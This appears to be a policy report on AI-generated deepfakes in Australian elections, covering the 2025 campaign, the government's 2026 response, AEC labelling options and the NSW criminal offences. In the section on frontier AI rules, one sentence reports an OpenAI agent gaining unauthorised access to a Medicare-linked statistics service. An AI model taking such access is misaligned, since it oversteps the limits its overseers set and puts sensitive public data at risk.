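In April, a fake video on Facebook appeared to show the Coalition senator Jacinta Nampijinpa Price passionately kissing the retired radio host Alan Jones. It had more than 250,000 views by the time AAP's fact-checkers debunked it, according to *Senator targeted in deepfake kiss clip with Alan Jones* (Elmas, 2025). Experts told AAP that it was hard to detect, though it had flaws such as slightly deformed fingers and skin that suddenly turned smooth. Elmas did not identify the maker or mention any label.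 If a private individual made the video and posted it without payment, the government's lapsed bill would not have applied to it.

Another video showed the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promising in Mandarin to abolish the Aboriginal flag. RMIT Information Integrity Hub's *The Repost #1* (2025) listed it among the campaign's deepfakes, along with a fake audio clip of the American podcaster Joe Rogan disparaging the foreign minister, Penny Wong. Researchers who followed Chinese-language social media told the hub they had found deepfakes that the platforms had not flagged.

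De Silva reports in *The election campaign threat that has parties worried* that Labor's own review of the election says its opponents used AI to spread disinformation. Leon and Scully, who examined memes and videos from the campaign, concluded that the major parties had avoided deepfakes altogether.

Attempts to count AI material give only a rough picture. Volunteers looking for misinformation at the University of Melbourne's Hunt Laboratory flagged 5 per cent of the posts they reviewed as "altered media", a category that includes deepfakes, but these posts were not a random sample of what voters saw. A second project gives a better idea of real exposure because it collected more than 22,000 advertisements directly from voters' phones in key electorates. QUT Media's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media* (2026), which announced the results, reports scam advertisements, impersonation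 and misleading claims but gives no figure for AI-made advertisements. The phone tool recorded only advertising, so it would have missed an ordinary post like the Price video.

### What the taskforce did and did not assess

The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce is a group of federal agencies that advises the AEC on threats to elections. The Nightly's *Australia's Election Integrity Assurance Taskforce misinformation warning ahead of Federal election* reported that, before the campaign, the taskforce had warned that people could use generative AI to produce false narratives and that most disinformation would come from within Australia. The taskforce's board reported on 1 July 2025 that the agencies had found no interference that compromised the delivery of the election. The taskforce assessed that the use of AI "did not interfere with election delivery" and was unlikely to have affected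 Australians' trust in the results.

The survey by Biddle and colleagues broadly supports the finding on trust. Just after the election, 77.9 per cent of respondents said that votes were counted fairly often or very often. People who thought false information was common were no less likely to believe this, once the researchers allowed for their background and political views. But they were somewhat more likely to think there had been irregularities in the count.

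Neither part of the assessment covers what voters believed about candidates. A person could have believed the Price video, changed their vote because of it and still trusted the count completely. In the same survey, 47.3 per cent thought people had often or very often spread false information about candidates and parties online. People who had voted against Labor gave higher estimates. The question asked for an impression and did not mention AI, so it cannot show how many voters a fake misled.

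The public was more willing to restrict AI than Parliament had been. In March 2025, 83 per cent of respondents told the same researchers that the government definitely or probably should ban AI-generated content from political campaigns.

Maley concluded that no false claim had a decisive or even substantial effect on the overall result. Labor won 94 of 150 seats, so a fake would have had to change a great many votes to affect who governed. But in the Sydney seat of Bradfield, the independent candidate won with 50.01 per cent of the vote after preferences, so misleading a handful of people there could have changed who won. There is no evidence that a deepfake did so, but neither the taskforce's assessment nor the survey was designed to find out.

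## The government's 2026 response and the rules being considered since

The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the committee on 1 April 2026, almost eleven months after the election for which the committee had wanted voluntary codes. It put off any change to electoral law until a parliamentary inquiry into that election had finished. In September the AEC raised labelling deepfakes as a possible change to its own authorisation rules. New South Wales had already gone further in March, when its parliament made it a crime to publish certain political deepfakes during a state election campaign.

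### One reply to two reports

The government's response covers both the interim and final reports. It groups the recommendations into seven themes and lists the relevant ones at the start of each. The government does not say whether it accepts or rejects any particular recommendation, so readers have to work out which passage responds to which recommendation.

The government's response groups all five interim recommendations under the theme of elections, which takes up one page. That page's subtitle, "Government is expanding digital literacy to safeguard Australian elections", addresses Recommendation 5, on AI literacy, but hardly addresses the other four.

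The government also misdescribes the disagreement on the committee. Coalition senators James McGrath and Linda Reynolds commented on all five interim recommendations and strongly opposed Recommendation 3, but the government says the Coalition commented only on the fifth. The government does not discuss the temporary deepfake ban that the Greens proposed, or say whether it thinks Australia should have a separate ban.

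### A labelling guide for businesses

In response to Recommendation 1, on voluntary codes for watermarking and credentialling, the Australian Government cites a guide called *Being Clear About AI-Generated Content*. The National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, released it in December 2025. The guide advises businesses on how to gain trust by telling users when AI has made or modified content.

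The guide is quite different from the code the committee recommended. Companies or parties that sign a code make commitments that others can hold them to. The guide is advice, and the government lists it among its resources for small businesses and charities. An advertising agency working for a party could follow it, but the makers of the fake pension video described in the first section would have no reason to.

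The government also points to its 2024 bill on electoral communications, which would have required a statement on digitally modified election material. It does not mention that the bill lapsed a year before the response, or say whether it will reintroduce the bill.

The government's answer on AI literacy is fuller. Besides the AEC's "Stop and Consider" campaign, the government promises a National Media Literacy Strategy but gives no date for it. It also lists a million free places on a short online course about adopting AI, and a secure service called GovAI on which public servants can practise. Most of this training is about using AI at work, which does not necessarily make people better at judging a video of a politician. The committee had also wanted parliamentarians to improve their understanding of AI, but the response includes no measures for them.

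### Waiting for another committee

Recommendation 2 was for a thorough review of possible codes and bans. In response, the government pointed to the Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters (JSCEM), the committee of both houses that reviews each federal election. In March 2026 JSCEM was still holding hearings on the 2025 election. The government said it would consider changes to electoral law after that inquiry.

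The Senate committee thought that election rules needed broad support across the parties. JSCEM has a clear advantage as a place to settle the question because the parties whose support would be needed sit on it. But a review of a whole election need not compare codes with bans, and the government did not ask JSCEM to do so in its response.

The government could again run out of time to legislate before an election. The Senate committee wanted a legislative response before the election due by 2028. The main prohibition in the 2024 bill would have started more than a year after the government introduced the bill. If a new law needed as long, the government would have to introduce it by about early 2027 to have it in force for an election in the first half of 2028.

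### What became of the guardrails

Recommendation 4 was to extend the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI to elections.

The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 in effect shelved the guardrails. The plan keeps existing laws as the basis for dealing with AI risks. In its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government promises to "introduce targeted laws where needed". The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), summarises this as a choice of voluntary guidance "rather than a comprehensive AI Act". In its reply to the committee, the government restates the plan's approach and does not mention the guardrails, so there were none left for Recommendation 4 to extend to elections.

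Relying on existing law is a poor approach for elections in particular, because federal law currently permits the pension video if its makers authorise it. The laws the Australian Government names include those on privacy, online safety, consumer protection and discrimination, but not electoral law.

Recommendation 3 called for new AI rules to fit with the misinformation and advertising bills. Both bills had failed by the time the government responded, and it did not say what the rules should fit with instead.

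The plan created an Australian AI Safety Institute and gave it $29.8 million over four years. The institute will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators on whether the law is keeping up. It "will not be a regulator", so it could not order a party or a platform to take down a fake.

### Binding rules return, but not for campaigns

Within months of the response, the government was again planning binding rules for AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* records that the new office opened on 15 July 2026 to design and legislate an Australian AI standard. The standard will include requirements on the energy and water use of large data centres, and copyright protection for creators. Five days later the government published a list of safety priorities. One of them, which the Attorney-General's Department describes as a "Digital Duty of Care", would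 make AI companies responsible for building in safety and dealing with potential harm in advance. Whether the duty would cover election deepfakes depends on how Parliament defines harm.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further on 10 November, announcing a regulator and mandatory standards for companies that develop frontier AI, the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly notify the government of incidents. Companies that didn't comply could face significant penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the announcement responded to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service linked to Medicare,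 the public health insurance scheme.

The duties listed by Xinhua and White do not cover labelling or fakes of candidates. They also depend on who builds a model, whereas the committee's Recommendation 4 depended on where people use it. A campaign could make the pension video with an older or freely downloadable tool from a developer that is not a frontier company.

### A rule the Commissioner can change

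The AEC could introduce labelling without a new Act. Section 321D(7) of the Electoral Act lets the Electoral Commissioner set some details of the authorisation rules through a legislative instrument, a binding rule made under powers granted by Parliament. Either house can ordinarily disallow such an instrument.

According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026), the power lets the Commissioner exempt communications from authorisation and set "requirements or particulars" for how authorisation statements must appear. The current instrument, the Authorisation Determination, dates from July 2021. It exempts, for instance, a media release that already includes the sender's name and address, and sets rules on the placement, format and language of authorisations.

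In September 2026 the AEC invited submissions, due by 12 October, on changing the Determination before the next federal election. Most of the topics are practical, such as the legibility of printed authorisations or the use of links in text messages. "Labelling of deepfakes" differs from these because a deepfake label shows voters how someone made the material, whereas an authorisation shows who approved it.

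That difference may limit what the Commissioner can do alone. A line such as "this video contains AI-generated footage" could arguably count as another particular in the authorisation statement. But a party that objected to a compulsory label could argue in court that the Commissioner had exceeded the power, because authorisations are meant to identify who is behind a message and the label does not help do that. Parliament could remove the doubt by amending the Act, but the AEC excluded amendments to the Act from its review.

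A label required this way would also apply only to material that already needs an authorisation. The party behind the pension advertisement would have to disclose that the footage was artificial, but an unaffiliated voter who posted the same video for free would not, and an anonymous account overseas would probably ignore the rule. Still, the AEC has the most influence over parties and candidates, and its staff already check thousands of their communications for authorisations at each election.

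### Jeff Pope and the bag of cash

Two days after submissions closed, Jeff Pope, who succeeded Tom Rogers as Electoral Commissioner, appeared before a committee of MPs and senators examining AI, most likely the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. He called AI a new threat that "amplifies and accelerates" the existing ones, according to *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), a report from the news agency AAP in The Queenslander.

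Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had campaigned on the issue with David Pocock in 2024, asked Pope about a deepfake of the prime minister handing "a bag of cash to someone dodgy" and another of him biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the AEC had no power to contain either. It could act against a deepfake of a senior government figure giving false instructions for filling in the ballot paper, because that would mislead people about casting a vote. Two years after the interim report, the legal limit was still the one Rogers had described.

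Pope suggested a legal requirement to label deepfakes. He also shared Rogers's worry about neutrality and warned that the more judgements the AEC had to make, the greater the "risk around that impartiality being challenged". Rogers had rejected a complete ban on AI in campaigns as impractical. Pope added that banning deepfakes entirely might breach the constitution's implied freedom of political communication.

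Labels would spare the AEC some of these judgements. If a party ran the puppy video without one, the AEC could act on the missing label without judging the prime minister's character. The bag of cash video would be harder to handle if the party insisted it was a genuine leak. The AEC would have to decide that the footage was fake before demanding a label, which would come very close to ruling on whether the prime minister had paid a bribe. In a close campaign, one side would see that ruling as partisan.

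The Joint Select Committee published its final report in November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It called for a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee AI and supported the regulator that Albanese had announced. It also wanted people to have more control over the use of their image, voice and likeness in AI content, according to an industry reaction in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. Such a right could help a politician depicted in a deepfake, whether or not an election was under way. But if the politician had to enforce it through a private lawsuit, other people could still upload the video again, a weakness Andrew Ray had pointed out.

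### New South Wales tries a ban

The Senate committee did not resolve the questions a ban would raise about satire, the Constitution and enforcement. South Australia was the first Australian jurisdiction to legislate on political deepfakes, and New South Wales was the second. The New South Wales bill passed on 26 March 2026 and took effect on assent. The state's government said the offences were similar to South Australia's. The offences apply to state elections, not federal campaigns.

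*Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026) describes the two offences, which apply from the issue of the writ until 6 pm on election day. Both cover images, video and audio that AI has substantially generated or significantly altered.

Section 189A prohibits publishing or distributing election material that shows a real person doing something they did not do. Written consent from that person is a defence. The maximum penalty for an individual is a fine of $6,600, six months in prison, or both, and an organisation can be fined up to $33,000.

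Section 189B covers invented people, events and places that a reasonable person would take for real. Publishing them is lawful if the material carries a statement that it is digitally generated. An individual can be fined up to $2,200 and can also face six months in prison, while an organisation can be fined up to $11,000.

In a state campaign, section 189A would almost certainly cover the pension video. It applies to anyone who publishes such material, so both a party that paid to run the video and an unaffiliated voter who posted it for free could commit the offence. Labelling the video would not make it lawful. A realistic fake of a crowded rally would need only a label, and a candidate could use AI to deliver their own speech in another language because they could consent to it. But anyone who released the pension video a week before the writ and did nothing further with it might avoid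 liability. Section 329 of the federal Act has the same gap.

The law gives satire little protection. It exempts cartoons and animated drawings, and the state government can add exemptions by regulation, though it told parliament it had no plans to do so yet. Roth and Gotsis list no exemption for parody, whereas the Greens' proposed federal ban includes one. A realistic video of a leader biting a puppy would therefore need the leader's consent, even if the joke were obvious. Pocock's two demonstration videos could have been unlawful if he had posted them as state election material, even though he told viewers they were fake.

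Roth and Gotsis cite an analysis of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, in which about 78 per cent did not rely on deceiving anyone. These used means such as humour and emotion, and more of them flattered politicians than attacked them. The sample is small and American, and it came from a database that includes only fakes its compilers consider significant. It still suggests that a ban which does not depend on deception could catch many harmless images.

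The same breadth could expose the offences to a constitutional challenge. Members of the state parliament disagreed about whether the offences were consistent with the implied freedom of political communication, and the High Court had already struck down a provision of the state's electoral law in *Unions NSW v New South Wales*. Someone challenging section 189A could ask why a label is enough for a fake rally under section 189B but not for a fake politician. The state could reply that a false statement in a candidate's own voice does more damage, and that the ban lasts only for the campaign.

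New South Wales relied on criminal offences for enforcement, so a court decides whether someone has broken the law, and electoral officials don't have the final word on whether a video is fake. This process is slow, and a conviction after polling day would not help voters who had already seen the video. Printers and others who had no part in the content have a defence if they could not reasonably have known it was unlawful. A state prosecutor would also have trouble bringing people overseas to court. Roth and Gotsis cite an ABC report from March 2026 about foreign Facebook accounts that used AI versions of Pauline Hanson, the leader of the One Nation party, to manipulate Australians.

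The 2027 state election will be the law's first general test. A party in New South Wales can still falsely claim in a leaflet that its rival will cut pensions, as long as it does not use AI to fake the rival saying so. More than 31,000 New South Wales residents signed a petition for truth in political advertising laws, which the state parliament was due to debate on 12 November, according to The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). The Australia Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, publishes The Point. Most Australians also appear to support them. Roth and Gotsis cite a 2026 report in which 81 per cent of Australians supported a legal standard of truth for political advertisements and 5 per cent opposed one.
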